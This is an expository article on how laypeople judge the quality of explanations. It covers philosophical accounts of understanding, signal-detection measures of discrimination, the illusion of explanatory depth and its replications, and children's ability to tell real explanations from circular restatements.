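# How laypeople judge the quality of explanations

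## What are people judging when they judge an explanation?

Most explanations people encounter are of things they could not have explained themselves. A doctor tells a patient why a drug lowers blood pressure, a newspaper describes how a virus spreads, or an AI system answers a question about tax law. In each case, someone without the relevant training has to decide how much to believe. Psychologists study these decisions by asking laypeople to rate short explanations or choose between them, varying one property at a time, such as length, technical vocabulary or correctness. Philosophers of science have asked the related questions of what makes an explanation good and whether feeling that one understands it is evidence that it is true.

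An explanation is an answer to a why or how question. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) recounts that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen analysed explanations this way and held that what counts as an answer depends on the context in which someone asks. That context often includes an unspoken contrast. In an example from *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000), a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. The question "Why does ice float?" can also imply different contrasts. Ice being less dense than water is enough to explain why an ice cube floats when a pebble sinks, but someone who wants to know why ice floats when most solids sink in their own liquid needs to hear why water expands as it freezes.

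### Four things a rating may measure

A person who calls an explanation good may mean that it is satisfying. Explanatory satisfaction is how good an explanation feels to the person judging it, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. The person may instead mean that the words and steps were easy to follow, or that the explanation is probably true. Or they may be judging how well they now think they understand the matter.

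An explanation can do well on some of these four and badly on others, as explanations of why ice floats show. "Ice floats because it is buoyant" is true and easy to follow, but it satisfies hardly anyone, since "buoyant" means little more than "tending to float". "Freezing traps tiny air bubbles, which hold the ice up like a life jacket" is easy to follow and rather satisfying, but false. Ice often does contain bubbles, but clear ice without them floats too. A chemist might give a true explanation that many readers could not follow, such as "Hydrogen bonds hold the frozen molecules in an open hexagonal lattice with fewer molecules per unit of volume than the liquid has".

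A reader's own understanding is harder to infer from a rating. Suppose a reader learns that water takes up about nine percent more room when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than water, so it floats. The explanation is true, clear and reasonably satisfying, and the reader reports understanding why ice floats. The same reader may be unable to say whether an ice cube would float in pure alcohol (it would sink) or whether a glass filled to the brim, with ice floating in it, would overflow when the ice melts (it would not). A reader who cannot answer these questions has learned a fact about ice but cannot do much with it. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as this kind of ability. People show it when they control a thing, predict what it will do, or say what would have happened under different conditions, and the more such questions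 they can answer, the more they understand. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having understood, which may not match what the person can do.

### The likeliest explanation and the loveliest

Lipton drew a related distinction between the likeliest explanation, which is most probably correct, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but explains almost nothing. The buoyancy answer has the same fault, while the bubble story is lovelier than it is likely.

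Lipton needed the distinction for a theory of how scientists reason. They often infer the hypothesis that best explains their evidence, but if "best" only meant "likeliest", the theory would be close to empty, because it would leave out how scientists judge which hypothesis is likeliest. So he proposed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Explanations give more understanding when they cover more phenomena, make more precise claims, describe a mechanism, unify things that looked separate or simplify the overall picture, and scientists also tend to think such explanations are better supported.

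If that is right, a layperson who prefers a satisfying explanation is doing something that scientists do too. Lipton recognized that this does not justify the habit, and asked, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" His partial answer was that the success of any other method is just as mysterious, because of David Hume's argument that nobody can justify inference from past cases without circularity.

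### Is the sense of understanding evidence of truth?

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct, though scientists and laypeople both treat it as a sign of correctness. It would be good evidence only if it accompanied accurate explanations more often than inaccurate ones, and Trout denied that it does. Alchemists surely had the feeling, and he supposed that the ancient physician Galen had it too when tracing melancholy to black bile. Trout granted that the feeling can also accompany a correct explanation, as it did when Darwin found natural selection satisfying.

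Trout then argued that when the feeling does not come from truth, it can come from hindsight or overconfidence. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how probable various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. Three to six months later, 84 percent showed a hindsight bias, remembering higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened. Explanations also come after the event, so an outcome can look inevitable once there is a story that leads to it. A 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed overconfidence. People picked the more frequent causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73 percent of the time at odds of 100 to 1, and 85 to 90 percent of the time at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000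 to 1. For Trout, the practical harm is that people stop looking once they feel that they understand.

Trout's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Neither experiment asked anyone to judge an explanation, and Ylikoski objected that Trout cited no studies of explanatory thinking. Other psychologists had also disputed the general overconfidence effect on methodological grounds. Ylikoski put more weight on experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works until they try. The odds figures also partly weaken Trout's case. They show that people were badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often they were right. Yet the people who gave the longest odds were right more often than those who gave 100 to 1, so confidence was still some guide to accuracy, even though it was far too high. The same may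 be true of the sense of understanding.

de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied to Trout directly and defended understanding as something that matters for knowledge. His reply does not rescue the feeling. In his later work, as de Regt and colleagues summarise it, he agreed that the feeling has no role as evidence; what counts is skill in using a theory. Someone may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and know all the facts about a plane's wings, and still not understand why the plane stays up. That person must also be able to put the pieces together into an argument. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, thought this too demanding, since a person can follow a derivation and see why the conclusion holds without being able to produce one. But he also thought that Trout's own positive account, on which genuine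 understanding is roughly well-supported and approximately true belief, asks for too little, because a novice who has memorised an explanation might satisfy it.

De Regt's move lets laypeople test themselves better, by trying to work something out from the explanation instead of consulting the feeling. But being able to reason with an explanation does not make it true. A reader who believes the bubble story can reason with it competently and conclude that cloudy ice floats higher than clear ice and that perfectly clear ice sinks. They would discover the error only by putting a piece of clear ice in a glass of water and seeing it float. A reviewer of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, raised a similar worry, that just-so stories seem able to meet his conditions for a correct explanation.

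Stephen Grimm, whose chapter de Regt and colleagues introduce, defends the feeling of understanding as conditionally reliable. People tend to feel that they understand when new information fits their other beliefs, so the feeling is about as reliable as those beliefs are accurate. Trout similarly allowed that the feeling seems to track truth only in people who already have a good theory. Laypeople usually have no such theory outside their own field.

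### Judging without being able to check

Anyone with a freezer can test an explanation about ice, but checking the content of an explanation usually takes knowledge that a layperson lacks. Lipton describes how Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, noticed that childbed fever occurred almost only in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. Semmelweis inferred that medical students were carrying infection from autopsies to the women there, and he tested the idea by making the students disinfect their hands. A patient on the ward who heard his explanation and a rival one about bad air in the district could not have run such a test.

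Experts are in the patient's position when they leave their specialty. Ylikoski points out that scientists must evaluate work in fields where they are not competent, so they rely on indirect signs such as a person's reputation or the field's general standing. A cue is any observable feature that a judge uses as evidence of quality. Some cues, like reputation, lie outside the explanation. Others are surface features, which a reader can see without checking whether the explanation is correct, such as its length, wording or technical terms. A cue helps if it accompanies good explanations more often than bad ones.

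Laypeople can also look past surface features and notice when an explanation contradicts itself, fails to address the question or conflicts with something they know. Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015), in *Motivated explanation*, list six things that people weigh: fit with prior knowledge, evidence, simplicity, credibility, breadth and depth. Several of these resemble Lipton's virtues. When the other considerations don't decide the matter, people rely on an intuitive sense of credibility, which Patterson and colleagues think is especially open to motives other than accuracy, such as the wish to justify oneself. But in studies they review, people who expected others to judge their answers processed information more carefully and were less prone to some biases.

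### Hits, false alarms and what a feature changes

Researchers need both good and bad explanations to find out whether a cue helps or misleads people. A *hit* is accepting a good explanation, and a *false alarm* is accepting a bad one. *Discrimination* is the ability to rate good explanations above bad ones. *Response bias* is a general readiness to accept or reject explanations, whatever their quality.

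Suppose three groups read the same 100 good and 100 bad explanations. The first group reads a plain version. The second reads that version with an irrelevant technical sentence added to each explanation. The third reads the plain version with a useful aid, such as a diagram that makes errors easier to spot.

| Version | Good accepted (hits) | Bad accepted (false alarms) | Total accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
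|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 30 | 90 | 130 of 200 | 0.78 |
| Technical sentence added | 70 | 40 | 110 | 130 of 200 | 0.78 |
| Useful aid added | 70 | 20 | 90 | 150 of 200 | 1.37 |

The technical sentence makes people accept 20 more explanations, ten good and ten bad, so they are no better at telling good from bad. With the useful aid, they accept ten more good explanations and ten fewer bad ones, and the total stays at 90. A researcher who counted only total acceptances would report a large effect for the technical sentence and none for the aid. A study that used only good explanations would be just as misleading, because the number accepted rises from 60 to 70 in both cases.

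The last column gives *d′*, a standard measure of discrimination from signal detection theory. It is calculated as *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A person who accepts good and bad items equally often scores zero. Response bias is measured by *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*, which is positive for people who lean towards rejecting and negative for people who lean towards accepting. In the example, *c* is +0.14 for the plain version and −0.14 with the technical sentence. When people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers compare the average ratings of good and bad items. Near the top of the scale, the gap between these averages can shrink simply because ratings of good explanations have little room to rise.

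A shift towards acceptance can reduce a reader's total errors when most explanations are good. Experiments often use equal numbers of good and bad items, but the mix people meet in daily life may be different. If 90 of every 100 explanations are good, a reader with the plain group's rates makes 39 errors (36 good ones rejected, 3 bad ones accepted), while a reader with the more generous rates makes 31. If 90 of the 100 are bad, the plain group's rates lead to 31 errors and the more generous rates to 39. One kind of error can also do more harm than the other. Accepting one bad explanation of a chest pain, for example, may do more harm than rejecting several good ones.

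The same arithmetic applies to Trout's examples from the history of science. Galen and the alchemists are false alarms and Darwin is a hit, but a list of cases doesn't give the rate of either. To learn how strongly the sense of understanding indicates that an explanation is true, one would have to know how often it accompanies true explanations and how often false ones.

### Who decides which explanations are good?

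Someone has to sort the items before a hit rate can be calculated. Researchers can ask experts to do this. Experts can detect subtle errors, but they can also disagree or share their field's mistakes, and they may value detail that a beginner cannot use. According to a summary by de Regt and colleagues, the philosopher Peter Achinstein held that whether an explanation is good depends on the values and interests of its audience. On that view, experts and laypeople are answering somewhat different questions. For example, chemists might rank the lattice explanation of ice first while ten-year-olds rank it last.

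Another method is to compare explanations that differ in logical structure. The researcher writes one explanation that gives a reason and another that only restates the thing to be explained, or one whose parts bear on the conclusion and another with irrelevant material. This needs little expert opinion and tests whether people notice emptiness or irrelevance, but not whether they notice falsehood. The bubble story counts as a good explanation under this method because it offers a cause, while the true statement that ice is buoyant counts as a bad one because it only restates that ice floats.

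Researchers can also use questions with known answers and count an explanation as good if it supports the right answer. This makes scoring simple and directly measures whether people end up believing true things. But an explanation can support the right answer with bad reasoning. For example, the explanation that ice floats on water because of trapped air would count as good because ice does float, even though trapped air is not the reason. The method also cannot be used for questions that experts have not yet settled.

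## Why do people think they understand how things work until they try to explain them?

People often judge an explanation by how well they think they now understand its subject, but they can misjudge their understanding even of objects they use every day. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of such misjudgments. Participants rated how well they understood various things, tried to explain some of them, and then rated their understanding again. The later ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

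Zippers were one of the test items. Nearly everyone can say that pulling the slider up joins the two rows of teeth and pulling it down separates them, but this only describes what a zipper does. To explain how it works, a person would have to describe the Y-shaped channel inside the slider, which brings the rows together at an angle so that the bump on each tooth slips into a hollow on the other side. On the way down, a wedge at the fork of the Y pushes the teeth apart again. Many people who feel that they know how a zipper works could explain little of this mechanism.

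### From the first rating to the last

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of how individuals differ in the illusion.

*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the ratings that followed. Participants rated their understanding again right after writing their explanations, and once more after answering a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism. For a hand-operated air pump, which Silk-Eglit and Kurtz added in their own version of the experiment, the question was how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. Someone who has written "you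 pull the handle and air comes in" may only now notice that their explanation leaves something out. Participants then read a short expert explanation and rated how much they had known before reading it. Finally, they rated how well they now understood the item.

The first six studies found that people rated their explanatory knowledge lower after trying to explain how things work. According to the blog Skeptophilia, the first participants were Yale students, and the illusion also appeared in less educated and younger groups. When the researchers warned people that they would have to explain the objects, their ratings still fell, but by less.

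The effect was small in a more recent version of the task. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people online to rate their understanding of devices such as helicopters and sewing machines. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60, about a fifth of a standard deviation, after people tried to explain the devices. Even before explaining, people on average claimed only a middling understanding.

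Both figures are self-ratings, so the drop shows only that people changed their minds. To show that the first rating was the mistaken one, researchers need an outside standard, such as correct answers to the diagnostic question or an independent judge's score for the written explanation.

### Why devices and not capital cities?

In studies 7 to 10, Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people overrate everything they know. They compared different kinds of knowledge, including facts such as national capitals, narratives such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the illusion was much weaker for facts and narratives than for how devices work, and absent for procedures. It also extended to natural phenomena, such as how earthquakes occur.

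Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested whether children also think they understand how things work until they try to explain them. They ran two studies, each with 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. They also had adults rate the children's explanations, so that they didn't have to rely only on the children's own ratings. The children showed this illusion of understanding, but not for their knowledge of procedures.

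In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) attributed the illusion to properties of explanatory knowledge that other kinds of knowledge lack. One likely difference is how easily people can test themselves. Someone trying to recall the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or does not. It is harder to tell when an explanation is complete, because one can always ask how the next part works. People also retell films and follow recipes more often than they explain zippers, so they have had fewer chances to find out what they don't know about how zippers work.

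In studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil examined where the initial confidence comes from. They concluded that the illusion is strongest when people can see a mechanism and work out an explanation on the spot. A person holding a can opener, for example, can learn a lot by turning the handle and watching the wheel. They may then think they already knew what they partly learned by looking, and overlook the parts they cannot see. People may also mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works.

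Later researchers have proposed other causes, which Meyers and colleagues review. Thinking about an object abstractly may hide gaps in people's knowledge of it. People may also overestimate how well they understand things they feel they should know. In one study, participants overestimated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market, and they considered knowing about inflation more socially desirable. Rozenblit and Keil had argued against this kind of account.

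People may also fail to separate their own knowledge from other people's. In the four experiments in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, participants read about unfamiliar natural phenomena without an explanation. They rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not. The effect vanished if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so the ratings apparently rose because participants believed the knowledge was available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, suggests that search engines and AI systems may contribute to the illusion in a similar way.

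### Did participants misunderstand the question?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz thought much of the illusion might come from the wording of the first rating. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood each item, which someone could reasonably take to mean how well they knew what a zipper is for and how to use it. The writing task then required a causal account of the parts. A person who rated their understanding accurately both times might therefore appear to have lost confidence, because they were answering two different questions.

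Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether the wording of the instructions affects how far people's ratings of their own understanding drop after they try to explain something. They had 83 students at Binghamton University rate their understanding of 15 objects and explain two, the zipper and the air pump. One group received the original instructions, while the other was told to rate how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings of each object. The drop was smaller in the second group, by 0.60 standard deviations when the two objects were combined. The combined analysis seems to count each student's two objects as separate observations, which would exaggerate its precision. But the instructions also made a significant difference for each object separately, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz reported that in the second group the drop disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

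In ordinary English, "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions or for an explanation of the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks this while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. On this view, people who face a hard question about mechanism replace it with an easier one about function.

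How much this weakens the evidence for the illusion depends on how one defines it. If the illusion means that people overrate their understanding even when the question is clear to them, the original experiments overstated it. But Rozenblit and Keil had themselves suggested that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works, and outside the laboratory nobody rewords the question to prevent that confusion. A car owner who mistakes knowing how to drive for knowing how an engine works may still dismiss a mechanic's advice.

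Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also expected people to explain objects better after comparing them with similar things. Before writing about zippers, some students listed items such as buttons, Velcro and staples, and described how they resembled and differed from a zipper. This made their self-ratings drop more. The students may have learned how much their explanations left out, or they may have marked themselves down because they struggled with the comparison. Nobody scored the explanations independently, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

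### One gap or a general loss of confidence?

The usual account of the drop in confidence is that trying to explain a zipper exposes gaps in what a person knows about zippers. If so, the attempt should not change their confidence about helicopters. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate how well they understood six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

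| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | All items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | (no such group) |
| 2: six devices | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena and policies | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

After explaining one item, people lost at least as much confidence in their understanding of the other items as in their understanding of the one they had explained. In the third experiment, this happened across quite different topics. For example, explaining how a speedometer works could lower a person's rating of how well they understood snow.

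Ratings also fell among people who had only copied the description. Meyers and colleagues point out that people tend to rate themselves higher the first time they are asked, and that being asked again may suggest to them that their first answer was exaggerated. Earlier studies with comparison groups had usually found no such fall. In the second experiment, the fall after copying was about half as large as the fall after explaining, so a study without a comparison group could overstate the illusion considerably.

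The evidence for a specific gap is weak when the explaining groups are compared with the copying groups. In the second experiment, the rating of the explained device fell by 0.36 points, compared with 0.19 after copying, and the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test. In the third, the drops were 0.21 and 0.15. The effect on the other items was clearer, with drops of 0.44 and 0.42. More people seem to have quit early in the explaining groups than in the copying groups, which could have distorted the comparison, but Meyers and colleagues note that the effects were smaller in the experiment where dropout was more uneven.

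Their data also bear on Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's objection. In the second experiment, the instructions for both ratings defined understanding as being able to state how each step causes the next. First ratings of the same six devices were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, as one would expect if vague wording inflates them. But ratings fell almost as much after participants explained a device, by 0.36 points compared with 0.39 before. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the wording does not seem to account for the whole drop.

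Meyers and colleagues consider two interpretations of the results. People may hold a separate illusion about each topic, with one failure prompting them to doubt the rest. Or the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which any failed explanation can reduce. The second interpretation is hard to reconcile with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that the illusion did not occur for procedures. But in an unpublished experiment by Roeder and Nelson, explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other topics about as much as explaining something harder did. Most people can presumably explain how to boil an egg, so ratings may drop even without a failed explanation. However, the experiment had no comparison group that explained nothing.

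Another result from the third experiment is hard to explain with the usual account. People who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item slightly higher afterward, but still lowered their ratings of the other items. Perhaps writing one full explanation reminded them how much such an explanation has to contain, so they held the other items to a stricter standard.

If the loss of confidence is mostly general, it resembles the change in response bias described earlier, in which people become more willing to reject everything. If an overconfident person lowers all six self-ratings by half a point, the ratings become more accurate, but the person is no better at telling which of the six things they understand.

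### Does explaining a policy make people more moderate?

The best-known application of the illusion is to politics. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues proposed in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) that people hold extreme views on complex policies partly because they have an oversimplified idea of how the policies would work. After trying to explain in detail how a policy would work, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect. In a third experiment, explaining a policy also reduced donations, which suggested that the effect went beyond survey answers.

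Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications of this work, with methods and analyses fixed in advance. Two, with 306 and 405 participants, followed the second original experiment, and one, with 343, followed the third. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them. But the key effects on extremity and on favouritism towards one's own political side were not statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio concluded that explaining a policy makes people more aware of their ignorance but is unlikely to make them more moderate, at least under the conditions they tested.

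Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) also repeated and extended the original work in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, quotes their conclusion that positions were more extreme when citizens set out their understanding of a policy. In its entry for the 2013 paper, FORRT lists these two replication attempts and counts both as failures.

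Several later studies replicated the drop in how well people felt they understood a policy, but not the shift towards more moderate views. One reason may be that people's political positions depend on loyalties and values as well as on beliefs about how a policy works. Someone who discovers that they cannot explain a carbon tax may still trust the party that supports it.

Other attempts to use the illusion have had mixed results. *I know that I know nothing* tested whether exposing people's ignorance of policies would weaken the link between disagreeing with a group and being prejudiced against it. An initial experiment found an effect, but the main study, with 492 participants, did not. Humiston's MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, started from the hypothesis that failing to explain a policy might make people more open to other views, but its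 title indicates a result in the opposite direction.

More encouragingly, Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had tried to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more when they heard the consensus of professional economists than when they heard the same consensus attributed to the public. The same happened after they tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Losing confidence had made them more willing to defer to people likely to know.

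### Explanations written by someone else

In all these experiments, people had to produce an explanation. A patient listening to a doctor or someone reading a website only has to follow one, so they may never discover that they understand less than they thought. Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, observed that explanations are always incomplete and that their gaps are hard to notice. Readers can miss a skipped step because each sentence makes sense and follows smoothly from the last.

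Readers can test how well they understood the zipper description near the start of this section by trying to explain why an old zipper often comes open behind the slider when all its teeth are intact. The slider has usually widened with wear and no longer presses the two rows together firmly enough to lock. Most readers will have followed the short description, but it did not mention pressure, and readers who did not need to use the description for anything had little reason to notice the omission.

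*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch an explanation are especially prone to overestimate how much they have understood, because they mistake understanding what they can observe for understanding the mechanism behind it. A video can clearly show a magnet falling slowly through a copper pipe and leave viewers feeling that they understand the effect, even though they haven't learned why the copper slows the magnet.

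Shallow understanding is not always a failing, since nobody has time to learn the mechanism of everything they depend on. Keil argued in 2003 that laypeople have rough frameworks for how things work and some ability to judge and rely on other people's expertise. His *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) adds that professional scientists may not be so different. A patient who knows they have only a rough idea of how a drug works can still choose a competent doctor, but would be mistaken to treat the feeling of understanding as evidence that the doctor's account is complete.

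Readers can partly check their understanding by putting the explanation aside and trying to reproduce it, which can also correct the inflated ratings that technical terms produce. A reader who gets stuck has found a gap, but can't tell from this alone whether the writer left out a step or the reader forgot one. An explanation can also be easy to reproduce because it is simple, even though it is wrong. After one reading, most people could repeat the false story that air bubbles hold up ice, while many would struggle to repeat the chemist's correct account of the hydrogen-bonded lattice.

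## Can children and adults tell an explanation from a restatement?

A reader can easily miss one skipped step, such as the missing mention of pressure in the zipper description. A circular explanation skips every step and only restates what it was supposed to explain. In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017) give two answers to why arctic hares have white fur. One is that white fur helps them hide in the snow, and the other is that they have white fur "because their fur is white". Both are true and both contain a "because", but someone who hears only the second learns nothing they didn't know when they asked.

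A child can reject a restatement like this without knowing anything about hares, by remembering the question and comparing it with the answer. Corriveau and Kurkul, in *Why Does Rain Fall?* (2014), chose circularity partly because the flaw lies in an explanation's structure, not its content. It also let them write good and bad explanations of similar length and difficulty. Neither they nor Mills and colleagues found a significant difference between their circular and non-circular explanations in Flesch Reading Ease, a score based on word and sentence length. So a child who keeps choosing the non-circular ones is probably not choosing them because their wording is easier.

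The preferred explanation may still be inaccurate. For example, Corriveau and Kurkul's non-circular explanation of rain, that clouds fill with water and get too heavy, is at best a rough simplification.

### From two years old to ten

In 2008, Baum, Danovitch and Keil reported two experiments in which 77 children judged circular and non-circular explanations of, for example, why polar bears are white. Five- and six-year-olds had only a fragile preference for the non-circular explanations, while ten-year-olds preferred them reliably.

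Corriveau and Kurkul found a preference for non-circular explanations in five-year-olds but not in three-year-olds. They showed 33 children of these ages pictures of two women, and an experimenter told the children how each woman explained four familiar things, such as rain and the growth of plants. One woman always gave circular explanations and the other never did. On average, the five-year-olds chose the non-circular explanation 3.5 times out of four. The three-year-olds chose it 2.2 times, about as often as if they had guessed.

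These explanations averaged 27 words, a lot for a three-year-old to remember, especially when comparing two. Corriveau and Kurkul therefore cut them to fewer than 13 words and tested 32 other children. The three-year-olds chose the non-circular explanation an average of 2.6 times out of four, slightly but significantly more often than guessing would predict. Memory may well have been the obstacle, but each experiment had only 16 or 17 three-year-olds, so an improvement of this size could easily be due to chance.

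The children also used what they had heard to decide whom to believe later. When the two women gave equally plausible explanations for parts of unfamiliar objects, both age groups tended to side with the woman who had given real explanations before. Only the five-year-olds also trusted her to name new objects, and only they said she was better at explaining. In the experiment with long explanations, the three-year-olds favoured her afterwards even though they had not preferred her explanations at the time. Perhaps they had noticed a difference they could not express. Keil observed that people often prefer one explanation to another without being able to say why.

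Even two-year-olds may respond to the difference when the material is simple enough. In *Evidence that two-year-old children are sensitive to information presented in arguments*, Castelain, Bernard and Mercier (2017) showed children ambiguous pictures, such as a cross between a bird and a fish, and asked what they saw. Another person then contradicted the child and gave an argument. According to a summary in *Trust me, I'm a competent expert* (Clegg, Kurkul and Corriveau, 2019), the children favoured strong arguments based on what could be seen over circular ones.

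### Judging one explanation or choosing between two

A child who asks a parent why the sky is blue usually gets only one answer. Mills and colleagues therefore had 53 children aged six, eight and ten first rate single answers to questions about unfamiliar animals, on a scale from two thumbs down to two thumbs up. One question was why pangolins, which are scaly mammals, climb trees. The non-circular answer was that they eat insects that live there, and the circular answer was that there are trees around for them to climb. The children then heard new questions, each with both kinds of answer, and picked the better answer.

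The older children did well at both tasks. Of the 33 eight- and ten-year-olds, 32 gave the non-circular explanations higher ratings on average, and all 33 chose them more often than the circular ones. Among the 20 six-year-olds, 11 succeeded at rating, about as many as the ten expected from guessing. At choosing, 14 succeeded, about twice the seven expected from guessing, since a child had to pick the non-circular explanation at least five times out of eight.

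Choosing may be easier than rating because a child who gives every explanation a thumbs-up can still pick the better of two. The child can also see from the contrast what a real answer would contain. But the pairs always came last, so practice may have helped, and some six-year-olds may not have understood the rating scale. Of the 15 who rated two extra explanations of familiar animals, only eight rated the irrelevant one lower than the sound one.

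Mills and colleagues then tested 87 other children, using a different scale and "how" questions, which have more straightforward answers than "why" questions. They told the children to judge how well each explanation answered the question, not whether it was true. This time all three age groups rated the non-circular explanations higher than the circular ones, although the six-year-olds distinguished between them less.

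However, the children generally did not rate the circular explanations as bad. In the first study, only the ten-year-olds' average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale, and in the second, no age group's did. Children in the second study were willing to give low ratings, since they rated nonsensical and irrelevant explanations below the midpoint. They seem to have treated a restatement as a passable answer, worse than a real explanation but better than nonsense. Mills and colleagues suggest that children sometimes struggle to keep the question in mind while they judge the answer, and so don't notice that it adds nothing. Other children noticed at once and protested, "that doesn't answer the question!"

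A middling rating was sometimes reasonable, because some of the circular explanations in the first study contained a little information. One said that baby tapirs have spotted coats because they have more spots at birth than adults do. This doesn't explain the spots, but a child who has never heard of tapirs learns that the spots fade with age.

### Does a bad answer make children curious?

At the end of both studies, the children could take home as many cards with facts about the animals as they liked. Children who rated circular explanations lower tended to take more cards. In the first study, the correlation was −0.43 among the eight- and ten-year-olds, but weaker and not significant when the six-year-olds were included. In the second, it was −0.24 across all ages, and −0.21 after Mills and colleagues controlled for verbal intelligence.

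These links are modest, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for about six percent of the variation in how many cards children took. The children were also equally interested in an animal whether they had heard a real explanation or a restatement about it. If a bad answer makes a child want a better one, we would expect the child to look for information about that animal in particular. Mills and colleagues think that noticing a weak explanation may instead make children want more information in general. Or some children may simply be both more critical and more curious. Every child heard both kinds of explanation, so the studies cannot show whether hearing a poor one makes children seek more information.

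### Do restatements sound authoritative?

In *Early sensitivity to arguments*, Mercier, Bernard and Clément (2014) asked children aged three to five and a group of adults which way a lost dog had gone. One speaker said she had seen it go one way. Another pointed the opposite way and said the dog went this way because he went in this direction. Every age group favoured the speaker who had seen the dog. Both speakers gave arguments for where the dog went, not explanations of why it went there, but the circular argument has the same flaw as a circular explanation.

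*Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults* (Jarrett, 2014) takes its title from a smaller pattern in the results. A minority of the four- and five-year-olds and of the adults sided with the circular speaker in all three stories, but none of the three-year-olds did. This is weak evidence that three-year-olds are more discerning, because a child who guesses has only a one in eight chance of choosing the circular speaker all three times. If about a third of the 84 children were three years old, guessing alone would lead only three or four of them to do so, and even a slight preference for the eyewitness would reduce that number.

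Another task gives better evidence that some older children give weight to an empty reason. One speaker gave a circular argument about where a cat had gone, and the other gave no argument. The four- and five-year-olds favoured the circular argument, while the three-year-olds and the adults had no preference. Mercier, Bernard and Clément suggest that the older children took the circular argument as a sign of dominance, as if the speaker had said "because I say so", and that the three-year-olds had no preference because they cannot yet make this social inference.

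However, the children may have been responding to the word "because" alone. In an earlier experiment that Corriveau and Kurkul describe, one speaker said that a ball was in the blue box because Camille always put it there, while another began the same kind of statement with "well". Four- and five-year-olds looked for the ball where the speaker who used "because" said it was. Children of this age may have learned that "because" usually introduces a reason, and may not always check whether one follows.

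Ma, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Children consider informants' explanation quality with their social dominance*, tested 202 Chinese and American children, nearly six years old on average, to see whether a speaker's dominance makes restatements more attractive. When the speaker who gave circular explanations was dominant over the one who gave non-circular explanations, the children still strongly preferred the non-circular explanations, by 1.10 standard deviations. But they no longer preferred to learn new things from the speaker who gave them.

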